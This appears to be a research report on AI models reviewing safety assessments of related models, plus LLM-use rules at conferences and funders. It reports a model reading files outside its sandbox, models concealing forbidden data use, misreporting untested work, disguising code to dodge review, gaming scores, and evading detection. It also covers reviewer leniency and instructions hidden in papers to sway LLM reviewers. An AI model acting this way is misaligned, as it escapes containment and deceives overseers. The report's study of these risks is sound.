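| Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos Preview | No account of problems fixed during development, some details withheld as commercially sensitive | Found the review's tone slightly too warm |
| Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5 | Nothing on how the model directs other AI agents, too little on its overconfidence | Planned new tests of both |
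| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Mythos 5 | Two related incidents described only in aggregate, an incomplete list of blind spots | Needed outside permission to describe the two incidents |

All five reviews were favourable overall. None of these models reviewed itself, but the reviewer always came from the same family.

The reviewer's task was narrower than a referee's. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare the draft on Opus 5 with the company's internal discussions and to look for misrepresentations in the draft and concerns it had left out. A report can pass this check and still be wrong, because the researchers may have overlooked something.

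This seems to have happened with Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use. In September, Anthropic reported that an outside partner had caught Fable 5.1, the model's successor, reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The partner investigated and found that Fable 5 had used the same exploit. The June card and its favourable review could not have mentioned this because nobody at Anthropic knew about it yet.

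The same September card raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Outside evaluators had caught these incidents, but Anthropic's own alignment tests had missed them. A reviewer that compares a report with internal discussions can't find a problem that neither mentions.

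However, a reviewer model with access to internal data can find omissions that an ordinary referee would not suspect. Mythos 5 found that the Opus 5 draft understated how often, according to internal measurements, Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. A referee with only the draft could have complained that the section was thin, but could not have known that the company had worse figures.

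Access to internal discussions also makes the reviewer less independent. When Mythos Preview reviewed the Opus 4.8 assessment, Anthropic found that it had come across information about its earlier review of Opus 4.7 and written a very similar one. Anthropic then told it to avoid discussion of previous reviews, but it still read the researchers' discussions of Opus 4.8 and could have picked up their assumptions.

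Readers see only part of what the reviewer wrote. Anthropic asked for a short summary suitable for publication, without commercially sensitive information. For Mythos 5, the reviewer also supplied a list of possible concerns, which Anthropic did not print with the review. Anthropic based its remark about the review's warm tone on comparing the review with that list, which outsiders can't do.

The Opus 5 review ends with a statement that Anthropic had revised the draft in response. Mythos 5 included this statement in the text it proposed, presumably before anyone had made the revisions. Anthropic printed it without correction, so it is probably true, but the reply beneath the review does not list the changes.

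There is better evidence that the review affected later work. In July, Mythos 5 wrote that the tests hardly covered models directing other agents. The gap remained in September, but Anthropic disclosed it, listing "relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios" among the weaknesses of its automated tests.

### Four ways for a review to fail

Suppose the researchers who tested Larch, the imaginary model from earlier, ask a newer Larch to review their paper. Their test for hidden mistakes is too easy, and the review fails to warn them. There are at least four possible reasons:

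- Shared blind spots. The newer Larch doesn't notice that the test is too easy, perhaps because the researchers used the older Larch to design it.
- Leniency. It notices the weakness but treats it as less serious than it would in a paper about an unrelated model.
- Refusal or partial work. It declines to discuss how a model might hide mistakes, or reads the abstract and skips the appendix that describes the test.
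- Deliberate distortion. It knows that the test is too easy and conceals this to make Larch look safe.

If Larch is lenient, the researchers could ask it only to list specific errors and ignore its rating, but that won't help if it can't recognise the error.

Related models seem likely to share blind spots when they review safety research, judging from other kinds of reviewing, such as the literature screening that Huotala and colleagues tested. Nobody seems to have measured how often related models miss the same flaws in a safety report. Measuring this would require reports with known flaws, and the flaws that every model misses are the least likely to become known.

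Experiments also provide evidence of **leniency**, although the effect on finished texts is usually small. The system cards add a suggestive case in which Mythos Preview, reviewing the Mythos 5 assessment, referred to "my alignment properties", as if it were the model under assessment. Anthropic pointed out the mistake and also found the review's tone too warm.

Mythos Preview may have written more warmly because it thought the report was about itself, but this is a single review, and the tone could have had other causes. Anthropic could have tested this by asking for many reviews of the same draft and telling the reviewer in half of them that the draft was about a different company's model. In the two later reviews in the table, Mythos 5 wrote that it was not the model being assessed.

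**Refusal** is easier to observe, and a reviewer who gets an outright refusal at least knows to look for help elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in a study of four leading models, but two Claude models often refused to help with such research. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 refused less often than other recent Claude models.

Partial work is harder to spot because a model can report results it did not check. Anthropic describes a puzzle in which Opus 5 had to choose the correct picture of a folded cube. In its private reasoning, the model settled on B because B was the usual answer to such puzzles. It then told the user that B was the only option on which the diagonals met correctly, although it had not checked them. A model reviewing a paper could similarly write that a proof is correct when it has only recognised the proof's general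 form.

Anthropic also found cases where Mythos 5 stopped a task early without giving the real reason. Measurements of the model's internal activity pointed to fatigue or a limit on output length, but the model mentioned neither. If this happened during a long review, the last sections of the report might get less attention, and people reading the review might not be able to tell.

Sometimes a different model answers the request. When Fable 5.1's safety filters detect a request related to hacking, they pass it to Opus 4.8, and they pass some requests related to biology or AI development to Opus 5. Anthropic reports that in one set of coding tests involving malicious instructions, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1.

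Anthropic expects the filter for AI development not to affect most AI research. But a paper about a model's hacking ability could plausibly trigger the other filter. The person who submitted it would then receive a review from an older model than the one they chose.

**Deliberate distortion**, in which a model misrepresents research to change people's opinion of its safety, is the most worrying possibility and the one with the least evidence. A model that invents a result because it has lost track of the data is unreliable, but it isn't distorting the research deliberately.

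Some Claude models have knowingly given misleading answers in other tasks. When Anthropic asked Opus 5 to estimate the chance that some code would compile, it repeatedly settled on 0.85 in its private reasoning and then answered 0.82, without explaining the change. A gap of 0.03 would hardly matter in a review, but the case shows that a model can report a different rating from the one it reached.

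Concealment can be more deliberate. In Anthropic's tests on its own systems, every Claude model tested sometimes hid that it had seen data it had been told not to use. The models were less likely to admit using the data when the instructions called doing so cheating. Anthropic's list of Mythos 5's shortcomings as a researcher also includes an attempt by the model to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

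In these cases the model was mostly trying to finish a task or look competent. None is an example of a model protecting its reputation for safety. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 found no long-running strategic deception. This is reassuring, but it becomes less reassuring as models get better at hiding things. In some tests, Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier released models at completing a secret side task without being detected.

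A model may also look more honest in tests than it is. When researchers suppressed Opus 4.7's internal representation of being in a test, it became somewhat more deceptive. In one conversation, it invented security flaws after failing to find real ones. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* reports that Anthropic considered the effect modest but moderately concerning, because part of the model's honesty might depend on its situation resembling a test. A reviewer that is honest in a benchmark of flawed papers might therefore be slightly less honest when it reviews real papers.

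No published experiment appears to have measured all four risks directly. Such an experiment would give a model papers about its own safety, some with known flaws, and compare its reviews with its reviews of papers about other models. The evidence for each risk comes from related tasks or from a few system cards.

### When is a favourable review evidence?

A favourable review is evidence that a report is sound only if the reviewer approves sound reports more often than unsound ones.

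Suppose that 90% of safety reports are sound, and that a model approves 95% of the sound ones and 50% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 reports, the results would be:

| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Unsound | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Share that are sound | 94% | 47% | 90% |

Approval raises the probability that a report is sound from 90% to about 94% (855/905). The gain is small because the reviewer approves half of the unsound reports as well as nearly all of the sound ones. A critical review is much more informative, since it lowers the probability to 47%.

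If the model approves 95% of unsound reports too, it approves 855 sound reports and 95 unsound ones. The probability that an approved report is sound is then 855/950, or 90%, the same as before the review. The verdict therefore provides no evidence about whether the report is sound, even if the review is long, polite and full of accurate remarks about the paper.

Approval multiplies the odds that a report is sound by the approval rate for sound reports divided by the approval rate for unsound ones. In the first example, the odds start at 9 to 1 and the ratio is 95/50, or 1.9, so the odds become 17.1 to 1. When the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and approval doesn't change the odds.

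General leniency brings a model's approval rates for sound and unsound reports closer together, which makes its approval weaker evidence that a report is sound. If the model approved 99% of sound reports and 90% of unsound ones, approval would raise the probability that a report is sound only from 90% to 91%. Shared blind spots have the same effect because they make unsound reports look sound.

A model could deliberately distort its reviews without changing its average approval rate for unsound reports. Suppose 80 of the 100 unsound reports contain ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong calculation, and the other 20 overlook dangerous behaviour by the reviewing model. The model approves 31 of the first group and 19 of the second, for a total of 50 out of 100, the same as before. But when a report might overlook the model's own dangerous behaviour, the model's approval is almost no evidence that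 the report is sound. A shared blind spot limited to that behaviour would produce the same figures.

We don't know the real approval rates for Claude's reviews of system cards. We would expect five favourable reviews if all five assessments were fair summaries, but also if the reviewer approved everything. To distinguish these cases, somebody would have to give Claude drafts with important concerns removed and see whether it objected.

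The specific criticisms are more useful than the verdicts because readers can check them. Anyone can look for a test of training-gaming in the Opus 4.8 card, and Anthropic agreed that it needed better measurements, so we can trust that criticism without knowing whether Mythos Preview is honest. But readers can't check what a reviewer leaves out. If Mythos Preview had noticed five gaps and mentioned only three, readers could confirm those three without learning about the other two.

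### Why related reviewers add little

It is tempting to solve the problem by asking several models. This works well if they miss different errors.

Suppose each model misses 39% of errors, about the share that Claude Code missed in the astrophysics papers of Zubeldia and colleagues. If three such models miss errors independently, all three will miss only about 6% of errors (0.39³), so together they would find about 94%.

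Now suppose that half of the errors have a shared cause, so that the three models either all notice such an error or all miss it. Of every 100 errors, the models miss 39% of the 50 with a shared cause, or 19.5. They miss the other 50 independently, so all three miss about 3 of those. In total, all three miss about 22 of the 100 errors, nearly four times as many as independent reviewers would.

A fourth or fifth model from the same family would hardly help, because even an unlimited number of them would miss the 19.5 errors with a shared cause. Three favourable reviews would feel much more convincing than one, although most of the errors that got past all three would be these shared-cause errors, which the second and third reviews could not catch.

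The figure of one half is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it for safety reports. But models' misses clearly overlap in other work. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, all six models missed the same 16.7% of the planted errors. If each had independently missed half of the errors, all six would have missed the same error only 1.6% of the time. Some of this overlap is probably due to errors that are hard for anyone to find, which a model from another company may also miss.

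A shared cause can also come from outside the models. If three reviewers read the same internal discussion, in which researchers explain why an odd result doesn't matter, all three may accept the explanation. Mythos Preview's near-copy of its own earlier review is an extreme case because, as a second review, it would have added almost nothing to the first.

### The judges in the Opus 4.8 card

Anthropic uses Claude models at many stages of an alignment assessment, including the final review. In the assessment of Opus 4.8, its predecessor Opus 4.7 summarised training transcripts so that researchers could look for worrying behaviour. A version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safeguards helped run simulated conversations that tested the new model. Opus 4.7 also scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles. Mythos Preview then reviewed the report.

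The objection is that all of these models come from one company and share much of their training. If Opus 4.7 treats a certain evasive answer as normal, it may omit that answer from a summary and give similar answers good scores in a test. Mythos Preview may later fail to flag anything odd in the results. The stages would agree, but that would mostly show that Claude models have similar standards.

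Anthropic acknowledges that the scores may inherit Opus 4.7's biases. It responds to this concern mainly with a label test like those in the previous section, but such a test can't detect mistakes that the judge would make regardless of the label.

The arrangement became more circular with Opus 5. Anthropic had Mythos 5 score about 3,200 test sessions in which other Claude models tried to provoke bad behaviour from Opus 5. Mythos 5 then reviewed the report that relied on those scores. If it had misjudged a kind of behaviour in the tests, it would probably have accepted the resulting scores in the review.

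The best reply is that people could not have read all this material. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts and used more than a hundred hours of expert time. A hundred hours spread over 100,000 transcripts is 3.6 seconds each. The experts inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts themselves. Without a model, most of the others would realistically not have been reviewed at all.

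Models that reviewed Opus 5's training, using summaries of roughly 1.5 million episodes, also found many answers in which Opus 5 sounded more certain than it was. A human team reading a few hundred random transcripts might have noticed that habit, but would probably have missed a problem that occurred once in 10,000 transcripts.

Anthropic also published the reviewers' comments, including the critical ones. Mythos Preview, for example, criticised a report on a closely related model for lacking a specific test for training-gaming. A model trying to protect related models would probably not have pointed this out. Outside groups also tested Opus 4.8, including the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents.

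This is a strong defence of using models to search large amounts of text, but a weaker defence of relying on their approval, because human experts check what the models flag far more thoroughly than what they don't. A person can read a transcript that Opus 4.7 flags as worrying and judge it for themselves, but nobody will open the thousands it doesn't flag, much like the discarded records in a literature review.

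The outside tests help because they don't depend on Claude's judgement in the same way, but they cover less. Publishing the comments helps readers judge the gaps the reviewer noticed. We can't tell from either how many problems every Claude model in the process missed, so the Opus 4.8 review is good evidence that the report was candid but much weaker evidence that it was complete.

### When models do the research as well

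People still choose the main questions in these system cards and write or approve the report. In automated alignment research, models take over more of the safety work, including proposing ideas and running experiments.

Some safety research by models is already routine. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, staff had the model investigate a way to steer a model's behaviour, translate prompts for safety tests and strengthen a system for running such tests. The card also includes examples of the model claiming to have tested something from end to end when it hadn't, and reporting a security problem based on a test it had never run. A reviewer that read only the model's account would have struggled to notice either.

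Anthropic has also let a group of Claude agents work on an alignment problem with little supervision. The problem was how to train a strong model using a weaker model's judgements. The agents proposed methods, tested them and shared what they learned. They scored much higher than human researchers had, but some also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

That problem was unusually easy to grade because the researchers could compare the trained model's output with correct answers, instead of asking another Claude whether the work was good. They still had to check that the agents had not cheated to get their score, but that is easier than judging an open-ended argument.

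Many safety questions, such as whether a new model hides its mistakes, can't be settled by looking up a score, so somebody has to judge the experiments. If agents can produce a hundred such experiments in a day, people will be tempted to let models review them too. The same model may then help choose the question, run the test and approve the conclusion. If it misunderstands what counts as hiding a mistake, for example, that error could affect all three steps.

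*Mirror*, the fully automated journal mentioned at the start, has gone furthest in this direction because it requires LLMs to make the editorial judgements as well. The subject, author and judge can be different models, but all three are LLMs and may share some weaknesses.

The simulated conference run by Li and colleagues accepted most of the LLM-written papers, even though the results in them were invented. An automated journal can avoid this failure if software runs the experiments and keeps a record that the authors can't alter.

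Studies of LLMs are also often cheaper to repeat than most research, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the experiment. If a paper reports that a model gives a false answer to 12% of a set of questions, a sceptic can ask the questions again without trusting the author or the reviewer. Repeating Larch's 200 programming tasks would likewise confirm that it hid a mistake twice, but it would not show whether the tasks were hard enough to catch a model that hides its mistakes well.

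## What rules have conferences, journals and funders adopted, and are they followed?

Most large AI conferences, leading medical journals and big public funders now limit how reviewers may use LLMs. The limits vary widely. Researchers have studied compliance most closely at ICML, where many reviewers ignored the limits. None of the rules discussed here appears to cover a model reviewing research about itself.

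### What the rules allow

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* surveyed the rules for reviewers at 63 AI conferences and 48 medical journals in May 2026.

| Rule for reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI use allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| All AI use prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| No rule | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| The venue itself uses AI to review | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

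Medical journals are stricter than AI conferences, perhaps because most of them follow the same recommendations on publication ethics. AI conferences write their own rules, and more than a quarter had written none. Among those with partial rules, AI conferences mostly specify that reviewers may use AI to improve their language, while 15 of the 18 medical journals forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript.

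We don't know how well reviewers follow the medical journals' rules. The same paper cites a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI, but those reviewers came from many fields and may have worked under looser rules.

Kim and colleagues compared the rules of computer science venues and a few general journals in 2025 and 2026. Most of the rules they describe fit into four groups:

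- Prohibition. Reviewers may not use an LLM at all. ICML did this in 2025, as did the computer vision conferences CVPR and ECCV in 2026.
- Limited assistance. Nature, PNAS and the conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) let reviewers improve their language. ACL Rolling Review goes further and permits tools that help to check proofs.
- Disclosure. ICLR and COLM, a conference on language models, did not ban particular uses in 2026 but required reviewers to report any use, even a cosmetic one.
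- Official tools. The venue chooses the model and decides what it does. AAAI's AI reviews are one example. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal, is introducing an AI reviewer that checks whether a paper's claims are sound.

Venues in the same group can still have different confidentiality rules. ACM forbids reviewers from sharing any part of a paper with an LLM, while Nature allows it if the tool is private and secure.

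The rules aren't converging. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, let reviewers use LLMs for help with language in 2025 but banned LLMs in 2026, while ICML became more permissive. Even experts can find it hard to say what a rule permits. Kim and colleagues list NeurIPS 2025 among the venues that let reviewers use an LLM to understand concepts, but ICML's organisers had earlier described the NeurIPS policy as similar to a complete ban. Two of those organisers, Alekh Agarwal and Miroslav Dudik, co-wrote both accounts.

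For 2026, NeurIPS told reviewers to use only the LLM it provides through OpenReview, and only on papers for which it had given permission. Its handbook describes an experiment, with details subject to change, in which every reviewer would have the tool for some papers but not others. NeurIPS later limited the experiment to volunteers, so the rule effectively bans all other reviewers from using LLMs.

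A built-in tool helps protect confidentiality because the conference controls where the paper goes. It doesn't stop reviewers from opening ChatGPT in another window, which is presumably why NeurIPS also hid instructions in its papers. In its handbook, NeurIPS warns reviewers about papers written to influence LLMs. Authors may not hide instructions to an LLM in their papers, but NeurIPS considers it a "gray zone" if they adjust their wording until an LLM responds favorably. Reviewers who use the official tool should therefore expect that some papers have been tuned for it.

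### ICML's two policies

ICML's program chairs wanted people to judge the papers, but they doubted that a complete ban on LLMs was realistic. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that their survey of past reviewers found them divided. Of the 74 people who answered the main survey, about 40% strongly preferred a ban when they reviewed, and about 30% strongly preferred to use LLMs. About 40% said that a ban on writing help would hamper them and that they might stop reviewing.

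The organisers therefore adopted two policies. The table is based on the rules that ICML published for reviewers.

| What the reviewer does | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an ordinary search engine or spelling checker | Allowed | Allowed |
| Gives the paper to a "privacy-compliant" LLM | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Asks an LLM to explain a concept | Forbidden | Allowed |
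| Asks an LLM to find related work | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Has an LLM polish a finished review | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Asks an LLM to summarise the paper | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Asks for strengths, weaknesses or questions for the authors | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Asks for an outline or a full review | Forbidden | Forbidden |

ICML defines "privacy-compliant" to mean that the provider does not train models on the user's data and limits how long it keeps that data. A reviewer could meet this condition with a university subscription, a consumer account with training switched off, or a model run on their own computer. Agarwal and colleagues concede that they can't realistically enforce the condition.

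ICML also gave an example of how to review under the permissive policy. The reviewer reads the paper, using an LLM to answer questions, then writes a summary, the strengths and weaknesses, and an overall judgement with reasons, all without the LLM. The LLM polishes the text only after that. This order is sensible because the reviewer has to commit to an opinion before the model edits the review. It can't remove the model's influence entirely, since the reviewer may have learned what the paper does from the model's explanations.

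Authors could require the conservative policy for their paper or allow either one. If they required it, any of them who reviewed for ICML also had to be willing to review without an LLM. Authors required it for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29.4%). In the earlier survey, about half of the 74 people who answered had said they would. Chance could move that figure by about 11 percentage points in either direction, which is not enough to explain the gap. People who felt strongly about LLMs may have been more likely to answer the survey.

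Among the reviewers, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% preferred the permissive one and 49.9% accepted either. ICML needed enough reviewers for the papers that required a ban, so it assigned 63% of reviewers to the conservative policy, most of whom had said they would accept either.

Reviewers who chose the ban seem to have followed it more often than those who accepted either policy and were assigned the ban. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on a sample of reviews, and it classified 59.0% of the first group's reviews as human-written, compared with 47.4% of the second group's. Both figures are uncertain by about six percentage points.

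### ICLR's disclosure rules

ICLR allows most uses of LLMs by authors and reviewers, but in 2026 it required both to disclose their use and held them responsible for anything false that the model wrote. Authors who used an LLM extensively without disclosing it risked desk rejection. Reviewers who submitted very poor reviews, such as ones with invented references, could have their own papers rejected.

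For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses an LLM to write or edit part of a review to also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. If they polished the review over several rounds, they should include what they typed in each one. Authors don't see this material, but senior area chairs and program chairs may use it. ICLR treats a large mismatch between the original and the final review as misrepresentation, and can reject all of the reviewer's papers.

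ICLR forbids any use of AI in the original assessment, which could make violations easier to detect than if polishing were allowed. A detector only has to distinguish unaided human writing from text that AI polished or generated, and Pangram did so almost perfectly in tests by Saha and colleagues. A dishonest reviewer could still retype the model's points in their own words, or not admit to using an LLM at all.

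The rule also makes disclosing LLM use more work than hiding it. A reviewer who discloses using an LLM to fix some grammar has to submit two versions of the review and a record of the conversation, while one who doesn't disclose it submits a single review. ICLR seems to welcome this, since it suggests that reviewers send their unedited thoughts instead of using an LLM, but some will probably use one without disclosing it.

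ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* divides common tasks into those that authors must report and those that they should report. Authors must include a section on AI use, which does not count towards the page limit.

| Authors must report AI use for | ICLR recommends reporting AI use for |
|---|---|
| Proposing or refining hypotheses | Brainstorming and finding research topics |
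| Designing experiments or commenting on the design | Suggesting experimental parameters |
| Implementing methods | Creating or editing code |
| Formulating claims in mathematics and helping to prove them | Drafting parts of the paper |
| Generating synthetic data and cleaning data | Making figures |
| Interpreting results | Summarising the literature |

The division makes sense in principle, because an LLM can do more damage by interpreting results than by formatting references. But some of the tasks it separates are hard to tell apart. Implementing a method usually means writing code, yet authors must report only one of them. Asking an LLM for research ideas could count as either brainstorming or proposing a hypothesis.

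NeurIPS requires authors to describe their use of an LLM or agent only if it is an important, original or non-standard part of their method. If a model helped to interpret the results of an otherwise ordinary experiment, the authors would have to say so at ICLR but perhaps not at NeurIPS.

There appear to be no figures on how many authors and reviewers follow ICLR's disclosure rules. Authors have some reason not to follow them, because several AI reviewers rated papers lower when the disclosure mentioned an AI agent.

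### The ICML experiment

In ICML's experiment, Kim and colleagues randomised papers to test whether a paper fares differently under each policy, and randomised reviewers to test whether people working under each policy review the same paper differently.

To compare papers, they started with the 16,877 main-track papers whose authors had allowed the permissive policy. They switched a random tenth of these (1,686) to the conservative policy and left the other 15,191 alone.

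| Average result | Switched to the conservative policy | Left under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Chance could easily explain the difference in acceptance rates. Based on the sizes of the two groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 points lower to 2.7 points higher under the conservative policy. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect on acceptance, but not a difference of a point or two, which would be a few hundred papers at a conference of this size.

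Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. This could mean that LLMs help people write better reviews, or that area chairs like long ones. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, the gap in ratings fell from 0.08 to 0.04. They also mention an earlier experiment at NeurIPS in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded with useless text.

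To compare reviewers, the researchers used people who had agreed to follow either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. They randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. They then compared the two groups' reviews of the same paper, using the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

The scores differed by 0.002 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Reviewers' confidence was nearly the same, and the permissive reviews were 199 characters longer, or about 5.5%. The area chairs' ratings did not differ in this comparison, but the confidence interval here is wide enough to include the small gain found in the other one.

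### A policy is not the same as LLM use

The experiment randomised the policy rather than LLM use, and many reviewers broke the rules, so these results don't rule out an effect of LLMs on reviewers' scores.

Papers under the permissive policy could also get reviewers who were banned from using an LLM, which further weakens the comparison of papers. ICML received about 34,000 reviews written under the permissive policy for these papers, or a little over two each, while a typical paper had nearly four reviews in total. Around 40% of the reviews in the "permissive" group therefore came from reviewers under the ban.

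Kim and colleagues reply that the policies did change behaviour. Among the randomised reviewers, Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews under the conservative policy as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive one. They think reviewers ignoring the rules can't alone explain the tiny effects.

The difference in LLM use between reviewers under the permissive policy and the others was small, at 12.8 percentage points. If using an LLM raises a reviewer's score by half a point, the permissive policy would raise the average score by only 0.5 × 0.128, or 0.064 points. That is inside the confidence interval, so the experiment could not rule it out. On a six-point scale, half a point from one reviewer could decide whether a borderline paper is accepted.

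Pangram checks only the text, so it misses people who used an LLM just to understand the paper. In the survey after the conference, the share of reviewers who reported using an LLM was 69 percentage points higher under the permissive policy than under the ban. If the true difference was that large, the experiment would rule out an effect on scores of more than about 0.1 points. But the survey groups were not random, because many people in the permissive group had asked for that policy. The difference among the randomised reviewers was probably smaller.

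The experiment is therefore better evidence of how adopting one of these policies affects a conference than of how LLM use changes a review.

### Who broke the rules, and why

The survey ran from 5 to 19 July 2026 and received 1,486 responses from reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs. Of the 732 reviewers who said they had been under the conservative policy, 165 (22.5%) had used an LLM anyway. Of the 425 under the permissive policy, 155 (36.5%) reported at least one use that the policy expressly forbade. The table shows how common some of these uses were in the permissive group.

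| Use of an LLM | Status under the permissive policy | Share who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming feedback or questions | Forbidden | 24.2% |
| Drafting an outline or part of the review | Forbidden | 16.2% |
| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | Forbidden | 14.8% |
| Checking technical correctness | Unclear | 40.7% |
| Expanding notes into full text | Unclear | 22.8% |
| Assessing the authors' response | Unclear | 15.3% |

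ICML's policy left a serious gap because it did not make clear whether reviewers could use an LLM to check for errors. It forbade them to delegate "judgement and critique" to an LLM, which surely includes finding an error in a proof. But it also let them ask about the mathematics, and it did not list error-checking among the forbidden uses. If error-checking counted as forbidden, at least 40.7% of the permissive group would have broken the rules. Evidence from planted errors suggests that LLMs can do this job fairly well, so a conference might prefer to allow it explicitly.

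Reviewers who admitted to questionable uses of LLMs often blamed their workload and lack of time. Many also said they had not known which uses were acceptable. Some felt the review was no longer fully their own, and one said the LLM had influenced their final judgement.

The rules had some effect. Of 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used an LLM, 61.7% mentioned the policy. Others distrusted the models, wanted to form their own opinion, or thought authors deserved a human reviewer.

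These figures come from volunteers, who made up about 7% of ICML's reviewers. Reviewers with a Gold award, which ICML gave to the top quarter, were 41% of the sample. Correcting for this hardly changed the results (23.3% and 35.9%), but the correction doesn't account for other differences between respondents and non-respondents. 9.7% of the reviewers could not say which policy they had been under.

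The true rate of rule-breaking under the ban is probably higher than 22.5%, because people tend not to admit breaking rules, even anonymously. The Pangram results also suggest a higher rate.

ICML gave area chairs no specific guidance on LLMs. Of the 160 who responded, 75 had used one. Nearly half of those who described their use had an LLM combine the views of different reviewers. An area chair who does this may miss an objection that the model left out, and no policy for reviewers can prevent that.

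### Why funders care about confidentiality

Funders generally have stricter rules than AI conferences, mainly because grant proposals are confidential. A competitor who saw a proposal could do the work first, whereas a conference paper describes finished work and is often online before anyone reviews it.

In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write critiques. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) argues that reviewers who use these tools may break their promise to keep proposals confidential. To get a useful critique from an LLM, they have to give it detailed information about the proposal, and nobody can guarantee where the tool will send or store that information, or who will use it later. NIH may make exceptions for technology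 that a reviewer needs because of a disability.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) makes a similar case in its *Notice to Research Community* (2023). It treats anything a reviewer uploads to an AI tool outside the agency's firewall as entering the public domain. It also worries that a developer could train a model on a proposal, whose text might then appear in answers to other users, and that a leak could make the agency legally liable.

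NSF bans uploads only to tools that it has not approved, so it could relax the rule by approving a tool, without rewriting the rule. Taylor (2023), in *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews*, reported that the agency had not approved any tools at the time.

The confidentiality argument is convincing for a free chatbot that may keep and learn from whatever people type. It is much weaker for a model that runs on the funder's own servers or the reviewer's own computer, because the proposal never leaves those machines. A funder that also objects to these models needs another reason.

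The European Research Council (ERC)'s *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) requires reviewers to keep proposals confidential and to do the evaluating themselves, a principle it calls "non-delegation". Reviewers may not ask an AI to assess a proposal's merit, even implicitly, or to summarise it to avoid reading it in full. The ERC (2026) announcement also bars them from having an AI draft the evaluation and from uploading any part of a proposal to an outside system. Using a private model to assess a proposal would therefore break the rule on delegation, even though it would satisfy the ban on uploads.

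UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, allows assessors to use generative AI only to refine their language. Under UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, they may not enter any part of an application into a tool, ask the tool to understand, summarise or evaluate it, or speculate about whether the applicant used AI. According to Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council*, the council similarly lets assessors use AI to correct grammar, spelling and formatting and to improve readability, but not to form an opinion.

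These funders disagree about whether reviewers may use an LLM to polish their reviews. A UKRI assessor may paste a finished review into an LLM to improve the English, provided the review contains no text from the application and no personal information. An NSF reviewer may not do so with an unapproved tool, because NSF's ban also covers "review information". NIH also forbids reviewers to share a critique with an online AI tool. The American rules are more consistent with the argument about confidentiality, since a good review usually explains the applicant's main idea, but the UKRI rule helps assessors who are not native speakers of English.

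UKRI can penalise people who break its rules by rejecting their own applications and barring them from applying again, even indefinitely. In December 2025, NSF changed its definition of research misconduct to cover fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed with AI tools, according to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*. The definition includes misconduct in reviewing proposals, so a reviewer can commit misconduct even if an AI tool produced the text.

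No funder appears to have tested compliance as ICML did. Grant reviews are normally confidential, so outsiders can't run a detector on them as they can on ICLR's public reviews.

### Funders that use AI themselves

Some funders forbid reviewers to put proposals into an LLM but reserve the right to do so themselves. Seven British research organisations, including UKRI, the medical charity Wellcome and the Royal Society, revised their common position in June 2026. Under the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, funders may process applications with AI tools they have assessed for security, but do not use generative AI to make funding decisions.

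This is consistent with the confidentiality argument, because the funder knows where the data go. But the statement doesn't define "process". Sorting applications by subject is harmless enough, but ranking them so that staff read only the top half would come very close to a decision, even if a person formally made it.

UKRI wants to at least halve the time it takes to process grants by 2031. As one of eight measures that begin in October 2026, it plans to explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial on past applications. Researchers will compare an AI's conclusions with UKRI's actual decisions.

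Such a trial can't harm any applicant, so it is a good place to start. But agreement with past decisions is an imperfect test, since human panels also make mistakes and an AI could score well by repeating them. The model's training data may also include results from projects that UKRI funded, so the model could recognise a successful proposal without being able to judge it. Using proposals written after the training data ends would avoid this.

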